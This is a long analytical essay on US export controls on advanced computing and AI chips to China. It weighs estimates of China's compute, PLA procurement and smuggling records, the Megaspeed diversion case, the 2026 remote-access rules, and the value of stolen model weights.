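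Perle had a reasonable point about the cost figures, which drew partly on what exporters said about themselves. But his point does not answer the criticism of the Pentagon study, because the study plainly skipped the question of other suppliers, whoever points it out. In the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Curbs Backed* (1987), his deputy Stephen Bryen warned that weaker controls would "hand the Soviets direct access to our technology". The panel had not proposed that, and *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of US Export Controls* quotes a statement that the panel's conclusions were not meant to recommend a greater flow of technology to the East.

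The panel's $9.3 billion figure was soon repeated without its caveats, as the Pentagon's had been. The panel wrote that it had not based its findings on the figure, partly because it took no account of how well the controls worked. The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports* reported the whole amount as lost sales, and *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* called it the yearly cost to American exporters.

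Comparing $9.3 billion a year in costs with about $1 billion a year in avoided defence spending does not show that the controls cost more than they were worth, because the two figures cover different trade. The Pentagon counted only the benefit of refusing certain direct sales to the Soviet bloc. Most of Finan's costs came from trade among Western countries, where controls were meant to prevent diversion, and nobody had estimated how much diversion they prevented.

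The two studies give some guidance on which controls to drop. Finan estimated that 94 percent of licensed trade was in goods below the most sensitive category, and that the commercial damage was greatest there because foreign competitors sold similar products. He assumed, but did not show, that controlling those goods did little for security. That assumption has some support from the Pentagon's experts, who found only 79 of about 2,000 applications, or 4 percent, important enough to include in their estimate.

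## Advanced chips: from computing power to military capability

The Pentagon's experts picked 79 important exports by judgement, and outsiders could not check their choices. Ten years later, *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the Commerce and Defense departments, proposed a more open way to decide which computers were worth controlling. It argued that controls on supercomputers rest on three premises: that some important military problems need very fast computers, that some rivals have the skill to work on those problems, and that governments can keep those rivals from getting the computers. The controls have no purpose unless the first two premises hold, and they don't work unless the third does.

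### A threshold for supercomputers

Goodman and colleagues turned the premises into two numbers. The lower one is the power of the best computer a rival can get despite export controls, either by building it or because companies sell too many to track. The upper one is the least computing power needed for any military job that requires more than that. The licensing threshold belongs between them, because a lower threshold would restrict computers that rivals can get anyway, and a higher one would allow a military use that controls could have blocked.

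The study measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). The lower number was 4,000 to 5,000 in mid-1995, and Goodman and colleagues expected it to reach about 7,500 by 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. One group of military research uses began at about 7,000 Mtops, and a group of operational uses, such as defending ships against cruise missiles, began at about 10,000. By this forecast, ordinary commercial progress would pass both starting points within five years.

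They asked the people who did each job how small a computer they could do it with. Americans often used far more computing power than the minimum. Designing the F-22 fighter, for instance, did not strictly require a supercomputer, so denying supercomputers to a rival would not have stopped the rival from doing similar work.

GAO reviewed the decision in 1998 and concluded that the government had applied the method badly. For Russia and China, the 1996 rules required a licence above 7,000 Mtops for civilian buyers and above 2,000 for military ones. Officials had not analysed the threat and could not explain the 2,000 threshold, which was well below the level the study considered uncontrollable. GAO also faulted the study for giving little evidence that the computers were uncontrollable and for not assessing whether rivals could use them. The study's lead author said the government had not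 collected the data needed for that assessment.

GAO found that Russia and China could not readily buy machines above 2,000 Mtops from foreign suppliers without restrictions. This weakens the study's claim but doesn't refute it, because the study also counted American machines that leaked out, and 17 computers had illegally reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

The gap between the two numbers soon narrowed. A 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker, and that few uses strongly satisfied all three premises. In 1999 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration (renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, in 2002) expected single commercial chips to pass 2,000 Mtops within about a year.

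### From one computer to many chips

The official case for controlling AI chips starts from the first premise. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) called the controls critical for limiting weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance. But the 1990s thresholds applied to single computers, and AI developers divide their work among hundreds or thousands of chips. A buyer can partly make up for slower chips by using more of them. The useful threshold is therefore an amount of computing power per user, and a shipment makes a new military use possible only if

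available without the shipment < needed for the use ≤ available with the shipment

Some uses improve gradually and have no sharp threshold, but the gain still depends on how much computing power the user already had.

The most demanding way to turn chips into military strength is for companies to train large general-purpose models that the military then adopts. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips to train its V3 model in 2024, and the leading American developers have since trained on far larger clusters. The military needs no training chips of its own if it can download the finished model. In 2025 BIS warned suppliers that training models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for possible military-intelligence use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A red flag is a reason to investigate and does not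 prove that any military used the model. The uplift from this route is how much better the new model is than the best one the military could have had anyway, including open-weight models from other countries.

A military laboratory that adapts or runs an existing model needs far fewer chips. A model with 670 billion learned numbers, about the size of V3, takes up 670 gigabytes if each number takes one byte. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, enough to hold the model and serve a modest number of users. Adapting models might take a few hundred chips, and running them for an entire armed force would take many more. Military purchase records are the best evidence of what laboratories seek.

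The third route is weapons simulation. GAO reported on a 1998 Energy Department study which found that faster computers help nuclear designers less than good test data does. According to the study, China would gain the most from faster computers, especially under a test ban, while a new nuclear state could design a simple weapon on personal computers. The House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers*, a chapter of the Cox Report, noted that China would also need software, test data and quality-controlled production to get the full benefit.

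AI chips also vary in how well they suit this work. Physics simulations usually need 64-bit arithmetic, while AI mostly runs on 16-bit numbers or shorter. Nvidia's specifications list about 1 trillion 64-bit operations a second for the H20, a chip it designed for China, compared with 34 trillion for the H100. China had also reportedly built two exascale supercomputers (capable of a billion billion operations a second) with its own processors by 2021, so its weapons designers already had substantial domestic computing power.

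The detail of a simulation also increases slowly with computing power. Halving the grid spacing in a three-dimensional simulation requires twice as many points in each direction and usually time steps half as long, which takes 2⁴ = 16 times as much computing. A machine that is 10 percent more powerful can therefore make the grid only about 2.4 percent finer (1.1^¼ ≈ 1.024).

The table shows what 1,000 additional chips would do in each case, assuming equally good chips and invented starting points.

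| Route | Chips before | Effect of 1,000 more |
|---|---|---|
| Large training run | 20,000 | A 100-day run takes 95 days |
| Military laboratory that needs 200 | 0 | The work becomes possible |
| Military laboratory that needs 200 | 200 | Little, unless its needs grow |
| Weapons simulation | 10,000 | A grid about 2.4 percent finer |

The same shipment can therefore matter enormously to a laboratory with no other source and hardly at all to everyone else.

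### When more chips add nothing

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country has a million AI chips and its military needs 10,000 of them. Importing 500,000 more chips raises the country's total computing power by half. But if the military can already take the 10,000 it needs from the existing stock, the direct uplift from the imports is zero.

This changes if the limit is something other than the total number of chips. For example, the military's work may need chips that run together reliably for weeks, and only 4,000 of the domestic ones may be good enough. The imports then let it fill a gap of 6,000. Software can also be the limit. If the laboratory's programs run only on Nvidia chips and rewriting them would take two years, the imports save it up to two years.

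The way a country allocates its chips can also limit its military's computing power. If the country has 1 million chips but commercial firms have claimed nearly all of them, a military that needs 10,000 and gets only 0.8 percent of the total has 8,000, which is 2,000 too few. If imports raise the total to 1.5 million, the same share gives the military 12,000 and closes the gap. The uplift is then only the work that 2,000 chips can do, even though the country imported 500,000. A government that can order companies to hand over chips is unlikely to face this problem for long.

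The example leaves out the first route, in which commercial firms might use the 500,000 chips to train a better model that the military could adopt without buying any chips itself. This may be the main way a large import programme adds to military power, so an estimate of its military effect has to include how much the models improve and how much of that improvement the armed forces can use. The 1 percent could also grow if the military starts running AI agents in large numbers.

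### How much computing power China has

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, counted China's chips in H100-equivalents. A chip's H100-equivalent value is its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of an Nvidia H100.

| Source | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
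| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

About 1.8 million of these would be inside China. A military that needed 1 percent of them, or 18,000, could in principle rely on Chinese-made chips alone, although ChinaTalk doubted whether those chips perform as advertised. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, by the American research group Epoch AI, reported in 2025 that Huawei's chips tended to have many defects and that the supply was split among many developers. These problems make a huge training run harder but matter much less to a laboratory that needs a few working servers.

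A companion estimate by ChinaTalk, based on the computing power that Chinese models would need for training and daily use, reached nearly the same total. The agreement is only mildly reassuring because the second method also relied on guesses, such as how American companies' AI businesses compare with OpenAI's.

Smuggled chips are especially hard to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations account for almost 300,000, including chips apparently missing from Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch AI thought that 10 to 80 percent of smuggling becomes public. That would imply a total between 375,000 and 3 million, so it also used reports on dealers inside China to narrow the range.

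ChinaTalk's lower figure builds on a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, which estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk counted each chip as one H100-equivalent, but CNAS assumed that about a third were older, weaker A100s, which brings its 2024 figure down to 103,000 H100-equivalents. Even so, Epoch AI's total is higher, mainly because it assumed that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer and much faster Blackwells.

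Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power differ largely because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* put Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that about 10 percent of the computing power added since 2022 had ended up in China. ChinaTalk's estimate is about 14 percent of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents including rented chips, or 9 percent without them.

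The rented chips are the least certain item and probably the least useful for secret military work, since a foreign operator controls the machines and could cut off access. ChinaTalk also said long-distance delays made them unsuitable for large training runs, but this is doubtful for a big data centre such as ByteDance's in Malaysia, because the chips in a training run mainly need fast connections to one another, not to the customer.

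### What H20 and H200 sales would add

China bought about 1.5 million H20s before Washington restricted them in April 2025. ChinaTalk counted these as 224,000 H100-equivalents, because an H20 has about 15 percent of an H100's arithmetic speed. But it also noted that the H20 is arguably better for running models, because it moves data in and out of memory faster. Nvidia lists its memory bandwidth as 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for an H100. Counted by bandwidth, the same H20s would equal nearly 1.8 million H100s (1.5 million × 4 ÷ 3.35).

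Another 1.5 million H20s would therefore raise the computing power inside China by about 12 percent on the measure closer to what matters for training, and by far more on the measure that is better for judging how many users or agents a model can serve. The United States lifted the H20 restrictions in July 2025, but China then restricted imports.

The H200 matters more for training because it matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has more memory. By May 2026, Washington had approved nearly 900,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips for Chinese companies, and suppliers had asked to sell more than 3.4 million, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). If all the approved chips had gone to China, they would have increased the 1.8 million H100-equivalents there by nearly half. The full request would have almost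 tripled the total.

Most of the Nvidia H200 chips approved for export to China had not arrived by July, when an American official said that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Beijing began admitting H200s case by case in August, but each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

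Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the quarter that ended in October, then stopped shipping. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, Nvidia sold 80,000 to 96,000 chips, or roughly 5 percent of the computing power already in China. A damage estimate based on approvals rather than sales would be about ten times too high.

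Business Today also reported that over 30 percent of the approved chips were for companies on a Pentagon list of firms linked to the Chinese military. Only Tencent, with 150,000 chips, was on the list when officials approved the licences. The Pentagon formally added the others, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, in June. A listing is a good reason to look into a company's military work, but most of these firms' computing serves ordinary customers, and the list does not show how they would have used the chips.

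### Does selling chips keep China dependent?

Supporters of sales argue that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips will keep writing software for them, which leaves Huawei with fewer customers and Washington with something to withhold in a crisis. The strongest argument against tighter controls, according to the Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, is that they risk handing Huawei a protected home market. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the same argument to Congress in December 2026. In *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, Goswami similarly argued from past embargoes that denial can speed up the search for substitutes and leave the target stronger in the long run.

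One reply is that China is already protecting Huawei. Beijing restricted H200 imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, according to *Nvidia повністю перекриває експорт потужних процесорів штучного інтелекту до Китаю*, a Ukrainian report from izvestia.kiev.ua based on Reuters. If China lets in only the chips it cannot yet replace, the sales fill gaps in its supply without making it much more dependent. Chinese chipmakers are also short of advanced manufacturing equipment and memory, so gaining customers would not immediately let them make more chips.

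Chips already in China keep working for years, which also weakens the threat to stop sales. A cutoff would hurt developers most when they needed to replace or expand their equipment.

Both sides may be right over different periods. Suppose, to use invented figures, that sales would add 500,000 chips a year, while refusing to sell would let Chinese industry make an extra 100,000 in the first year, 200,000 in the second and so on. After three years, sales would have added 1.5 million chips and refusal 600,000. Refusal would not catch up until the ninth year, when both totals would reach 4.5 million. If the extra Chinese output instead started at 250,000 and grew by that amount each year, refusal would catch up in the third year. The argument for sales therefore depends on how fast Chinese production grows in response to losing Nvidia's chips, and on when a war is most likely.

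As of late 2026, the case for sales looks weak in the short run because China has shown that it will limit its dependence. The case could still be right in the long run if Chinese chipmakers overcome their production problems.

### American rules in December 2026

The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that the US government allows companies to sell to China. Since January 2026, BIS has considered applications for H200-class chips case by case, and the government takes 25 percent of the revenue. Nvidia is not currently shipping the chips, so the licences already granted have little effect.

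The newer restriction covers remote access. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was not itself an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and Chinese companies rented advanced chips in Southeast Asia. In November, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop such rentals from being used to get around the controls on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this is an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November, although Stuttaford's *Nvidia* (2026) described it as "proposed". The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may still revise the rule.

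The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The threshold applies to the combined total of linked data centres. Data centres that were already providing this much have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Much of the rented computing power in ChinaTalk's estimate could therefore disappear, depending on how many licences BIS grants.

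A limit of 750 chips targets the first route, large training runs. It still allows a military laboratory's small-scale work, though such a laboratory may be unwilling to send secret data abroad. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) reports that in January 2025 BIS had treated 26.9 million units a year per recipient, or about 1,700 H100s, as too little to pose a significant security risk. The two limits apply to different transactions, but neither helps estimate uplift unless officials can name the military work that becomes possible above it. GAO made much the same complaint about the 2,000 Mtops threshold.

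The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-headquartered companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. Parts of the rule may face a legal challenge. BIS maintains that its 2023 rules already barred chip exports for this kind of rental, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), but WilmerHale points out that the agency had urged Congress to give it authority over remote access.

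Congress may soon go further. By 4 December its leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence package, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, but the package had not yet passed. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access, and the Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location or inventory of exported chips. That would help investigators find smuggled chips but would not show how they were used. GAO noted the same weakness in 1998, when American inspectors could check where an exported supercomputer was but not what it was doing.

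## Advanced chips: what procurement and smuggling records show

Much of the case that American chips are strengthening China's military rests on purchasing records. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) advertises many of its smaller purchases online, and researchers have searched thousands of these notices for Nvidia products.

A procurement or smuggling record may show that a military buyer asked for a chip, that a supplier won a contract to provide it, that the chip arrived, or that the buyer used it for military work. There is marginal uplift only if that work made Chinese forces more capable than they would have been with other chips. Most public records show only the request or the contract.

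### Requests and contracts

The best-known search of procurement records is WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese firms, analysed more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 named a specific AI chip model, and the buyers came from nearly every branch of the PLA.

According to the New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026), some of the procurement records show suppliers agreeing to deliver Nvidia chips, but none documents the final delivery. John Costello, who wrote WireScreen's report, still told the newspaper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. He is probably right that some chips arrived, but that is an inference from the contracts. The PLA would have had little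 reason to keep hiring these suppliers for six years if none of them ever delivered.

Some of the 540 records may also repeat the same need. According to The New York Times, the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a military research centre, could not complete some purchases after the United States imposed controls, and had to advertise them again in another form. If WireScreen counted both versions, the controls increased the number of requests by blocking purchases that were then advertised again. The A100 appears in 177 records, more than any other chip, but the United States did not ban its sale to China until October 2022, so some of those records may date from before the ban.

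*Silicon Twist*, an earlier study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used a similar search. It covered 66,000 purchase records from 2020 and found 24 contracts for a total of 97 AI chips, or about four per contract. Nearly all the chips were of American design. Contracts are better evidence than requests.

CSET's newer work covers far more documents, but mostly from earlier stages of buying. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) used keywords and a language model to identify more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments, and none was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the PLA adopted any of the results, but they conclude that relaxing chip controls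 will make it easier for the PLA to build AI for command and surveillance. The study is weak evidence for that conclusion because it left most of the semiconductor requests to later research.

In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026), McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. They concluded that access to advanced American computing will help the PLA develop military AI, but acknowledged that the documents do not let them assess how many American chips the PLA uses. Their conclusion is very likely correct, but it would be correct even if the benefit were tiny.

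In July 2026, the business magazine The Wire China compared Nvidia's list of more than 120 Chinese partner companies with WireScreen's database of contract awards. At least 23 partners had won contracts since 2022 to supply organisations that the US government has blacklisted for ties to China's military. The average contract was worth about $250,000. The records do not show that every contract included Nvidia products, and these companies also sell other equipment. An Nvidia spokesperson said that companies are free to join the partner network and that joining does not mean they receive products from Nvidia. If so, the overlap is a reason to doubt how closely Nvidia vets its partners, but it is little evidence of where the chips went.

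In June 2026, Bloomberg reporters identified at least seven universities with military ties that were trying to buy or rent Nvidia's H200 chips. They could not establish whether any had succeeded, and found no sign that any had broken export rules. NDTV was less careful when it summarised a Reuters review, reporting that H200s were already reaching the PLA. It cited a military medical university's tender for eight of them and another university's search for a company to rent some out, but neither tender shows that the university obtained any chips.

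### Typical purchases

The examples below come from The New York Times, McFaul and Bresnick, NDTV, Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers*, and the study *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) by C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks.

| Buyer | Equipment | Stated use | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military cyber unit | 4 servers with A100s | Includes password cracking | Request |
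| PLA research laboratory | 16 H100s | Modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics | Request |
| Air Force Medical University | 8 H200s | Medical AI and biosurveillance | Request |
| Users of a military procurement portal | At least 8 H20s | Running a large DeepSeek model | Request |
| Shanghai Maritime University | 2 A800s and 10 gaming chips | Remote control of a container terminal | Request |
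| State telecommunications institute | 4 A100s | Managing communications | Contract |

A large AI server usually holds eight chips, so several of these buyers wanted one or two servers. The military uses are plausible. For instance, modelling how an object appears on radar and infrared sensors could help engineers design a stealthier aircraft or a better missile seeker.

The New York Times reported that the buyers included units that simulate nuclear explosions, plan war games and carry out cyberattacks. These units also have ordinary computing to do, so their military roles do not establish what they wanted the chips for. The password-cracking request is stronger evidence of intended use because the cyber unit specified the program that the servers had to run.

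Many of the university purchases have civilian purposes. C4ADS flagged Shanghai Maritime University because it had supplied a ship-design institute that belongs to a state defence company. That link justifies scrutiny, but it is not evidence that the university's container-terminal computer would be used for naval work. But a university that buys chips for research can also sell the results to the armed forces. CSET's study of contract awards, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, found the defence-linked universities known as the "Seven Sons of National Defense" among the top winners of military AI contracts. Some military use of American chips will therefore never appear in military purchase records.

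A few contracts are much larger. The biggest that WireScreen found was worth about $55 million, for a cluster of 474 computers at the National University of Defense Technology, which has been on the US trade blacklist since 2015. The announcement does not specify which chips the cluster uses. C4ADS found that Chinese universities paid an average of about $30,000 for each restricted chip. At that price, $55 million would buy at most about 1,800 chips, even if none of it were spent on other equipment.

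The PLA also rents computing power. Its logistics force signed an agreement to buy about $2.8 million of computing time from a Chinese company. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, that would pay for 160 chips running continuously for a year. The chips stay in a commercial data centre and serve civilian customers too, so a search for military purchases of hardware would miss them.

### Evidence of delivery and use

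The best evidence that restricted chips were delivered concerns universities. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers* reports a Reuters finding that four universities completed purchases of servers with restricted Nvidia chips in 2025 and 2026. One of them, the Harbin Institute of Technology, which works on missiles and satellites, bought a system with eight A100s.

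C4ADS (2026) used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, or about $268,000 per shipment. A trade record is better evidence of delivery than a contract because it records an actual shipment. But the importer may be a dealer, and the record does not show who eventually uses the chips.

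Government actions can partly fill gaps in procurement records. In 2022 a Chinese company called Sitonholy won a contract worth about $117,000 to supply high-speed processors to a military cyber unit, according to The Wire China. The records do not show whether it delivered them. Two years later the US Commerce Department sanctioned the company for acquiring American goods to support the PLA's modernisation. The sanction suggests that officials had evidence beyond the tender, but it does not establish whether Sitonholy filled this order.

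Bloomberg identified more than 25 universities and laboratories with military ties that were using or seeking older Nvidia chips, and several blacklisted institutions said on their own websites that they already had them. But Bloomberg's records go back to 2011, so the institutions may have bought some of the chips legally.

None of these sources measures a gain in military capability. The closest is the November 2026 annual report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional body. According to SANA, the Syrian state news agency, the report describes Chinese exercises this year in which AI recognised targets and helped allocate fire among weapons. This is evidence that the PLA is learning to use AI, but it does not link the exercises to American chips.

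The commission cited CSET's April assessment for the claim that the PLA is seeking Nvidia chips, so its report is not independent evidence, although news coverage could easily make it seem so. The commission also reported that Chinese researchers regard a shortage of realistic and varied data as an obstacle to better drone perception. More chips will not help much where data is the bottleneck.

### Do a few chips matter?

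Nvidia argues that the number of chips involved is too small to matter. Its spokesperson John Rizzo told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on networks of 100,000 chips or more, far more than the PLA had requested. The company called it "silly" to think that China's military relied on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" (graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI), and said China has enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare".

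The PLA has sought far more than "a few dozen" chips. Even at one chip per record, WireScreen's 540 records would amount to many times that number. "A few dozen" could still be right for the chips the PLA received, because nobody outside China has a count of deliveries.

Adapting a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so the comparison with 100,000 chips is misleading. Michael Deng, a Bloomberg analyst, told Bloomberg that one eight-chip server is enough to adapt a leading Chinese open-weight model for cyber operations or autonomous weapons development.

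For example, the laboratory that requested 16 H100s wanted to use, among others, a model with about 70 billion parameters. A common way of retraining all of them needs roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes in total. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes, which is enough. Methods that adjust only a small share of the parameters need far fewer chips.

So a few chips can do useful military work, but needing only a few also makes them easier to replace. A laboratory that needs eight American chips may be able to use 20 or 30 Chinese ones instead. ChinaTalk estimates China's domestic supply at the equivalent of about 900,000 H100s, far more than all the known military requests combined. This is the strongest part of Nvidia's argument, and the fact that eight chips can do a lot does not rebut it.

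The better reply is about quality, since Deng said that adapting a model would run significantly faster on H200s than on Chinese chips. Suppose, with invented figures, that a job takes two weeks on an H200 server and six weeks on a Chinese one. Each time the laboratory runs the job, the H200 server saves it four weeks or, if the job divides evenly among three servers, the cost of two more Chinese servers. Both savings are real, but neither gives China a capability it would otherwise lack. The uplift would be much larger if Chinese chips or their software could not do the job at all.

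### What the demand shows about Chinese chips

PLA buyers must expect some advantage from American chips over Chinese ones, because they go to great trouble to get them despite official pressure to buy Chinese products. WireScreen found that buyers faced failed tenders and supplier shortages, and that some of the companies bidding to supply them had only one employee. Military units also tried to combine Nvidia chips with servers from approved Chinese brands so that the purchase would look domestic.

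The Chinese military's preference for foreign AI chips seems to have weakened. In the 2020 records, CSET found no orders for high-end Chinese AI chips. Many of the newer requests that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed require domestic technology. The New York Times also cites a finding by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, that the military has awarded contracts to companies for which Huawei's AI chips were a key selling point. Because the studies used different methods, comparing them can't show how fast the change happened. Some units appear to want Nvidia chips, while others appear to accept Huawei's, either by choice or because they have to.

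Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* describes China's policy as a hedge in which the country invests in domestic production while its companies keep buying foreign technology. On that view, continued demand for Nvidia chips shows that they are still better for some purposes, but not that the military needs them.

The size of the uplift depends on the type of advantage. The US-China Commission judged that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips still lag behind Nvidia's and AMD's, and Stan reports that it also listed Nvidia's CUDA software among the areas where China trails. Software could explain why the A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, remained popular for so long, since a laboratory that switches to Chinese chips has to rewrite its programs. But it would have to do that only once, whereas any advantage in speed or reliability would last until Chinese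 chips catch up.

The New York Times raised the possibility that military organisations were acquiring the chips to look for vulnerabilities or to copy the technology. Buyers with those aims may not want the chips for computing. A handful would be enough, and the benefit would not depend on the chips' speed.

The commission also said American export controls were largely responsible for a "substantial" gap in computing power between the United States and China, but a national gap does not show that the PLA itself is short of chips.

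The failed tenders are a better basis for estimating how much the chips help the military. Costello told The New York Times that the PLA took about a year to adapt to the controls, partly by finding new suppliers and partly by lowering some of its technical requirements. For the affected projects, that year is the closest figure in the public records to an estimate of time saved, because it indicates how long buyers struggled after their usual supply stopped. But it measures a delay in buying equipment, not in fielding weapons. A researcher could learn more by tracking what each unit did after a tender failed. Nvidia chips would have added little for a unit that bought Huawei chips and finished its project on time, but they would have saved up to a year for one that spent a year waiting for another supplier.

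Prices could also help estimate how much smuggled chips are worth to a military buyer. If the buyer pays $30,000 for a smuggled American chip when a Chinese chip that does the same work costs $15,000 (both figures are illustrative), it expects the American chip to be worth at least $15,000 more. That expectation may be wrong.

### Megaspeed and the December hearings

The largest allegations of diversion involve far more chips than the military tenders do. US prosecutors have accused employees at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that was sending them on to China, according to Epoch AI. Reuters found Chinese computing projects worth more than $3 billion that use restricted Nvidia chips, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea.

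The most prominent case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS, which also found that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) reported that American visitors to a site in Malaysia had found Megaspeed's Nvidia orders still in their boxes. Later reporting by Bloomberg suggested that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had imported.

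This is good evidence that something is wrong with the accounts, but the missing chips are not necessarily in China. They could be in storage or in another country, and the chips in boxes might have been kept there until a building was ready or until they could be smuggled. Even if investigators trace the chips to China, they would still have to identify who runs them to connect them to the armed forces. A buyer of tens of thousands of chips is more likely to be building a commercial data centre than a military laboratory of the kind that appears in the tenders. In that case, the military would benefit mainly from any models that commercial developers trained on the chips.

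Nvidia's Jensen Huang testified about the case before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, that Nvidia was still investigating, and that no company could stop smuggling alone. According to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026), he had earlier been certain that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China and that China was not using American chips to train its weapons. When questioned in the House on 1 December, he mostly answered that he did not know or could not recall.

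Huang's earlier assurances therefore deserve little weight as evidence that diversion was rare. There was already some reason to doubt how much Nvidia knew about diversion. Gregory Allen told NPR that the company's export-control executives admitted to him in 2025 that they had not read news reports about smuggling tactics. But Nvidia's ignorance would not show that chips reached the PLA. Huang's beliefs are mainly relevant to whether Nvidia broke the law.

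The senators treated the harm as established. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, saying that national security "was jeopardized", and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, saying that Nvidia had sold China nearly a million advanced chips, including some to Chinese military companies. If she meant H200s, her figure is close to the number of H200-class chips that the US government had approved, most of which never shipped. Neither senator estimated the military damage in their opening statements, and Warren called the hearing the start of the committee's work to find out how much damage there had been.

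## Model weights: what a stolen copy would add

A laboratory with smuggled chips still needs a model to run on them. It can train one, download an open-weight model for free, or steal the weights of a better model from the company that trained it. How much the theft adds depends largely on how good the models are that the laboratory could train or download instead.

### What the thief gets

Stolen weights take much less work to use than a stolen weapon design. Soviet scientists worked for years to turn Klaus Fuchs's description into a bomb, whereas a copied model is a finished product that outsiders can run quickly. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June 2026. Staff at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the weights, ran the model on their own cloud servers and had a full set of test results the next month,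 according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). They checked their setup by reproducing some of the scores that Z.ai had published.

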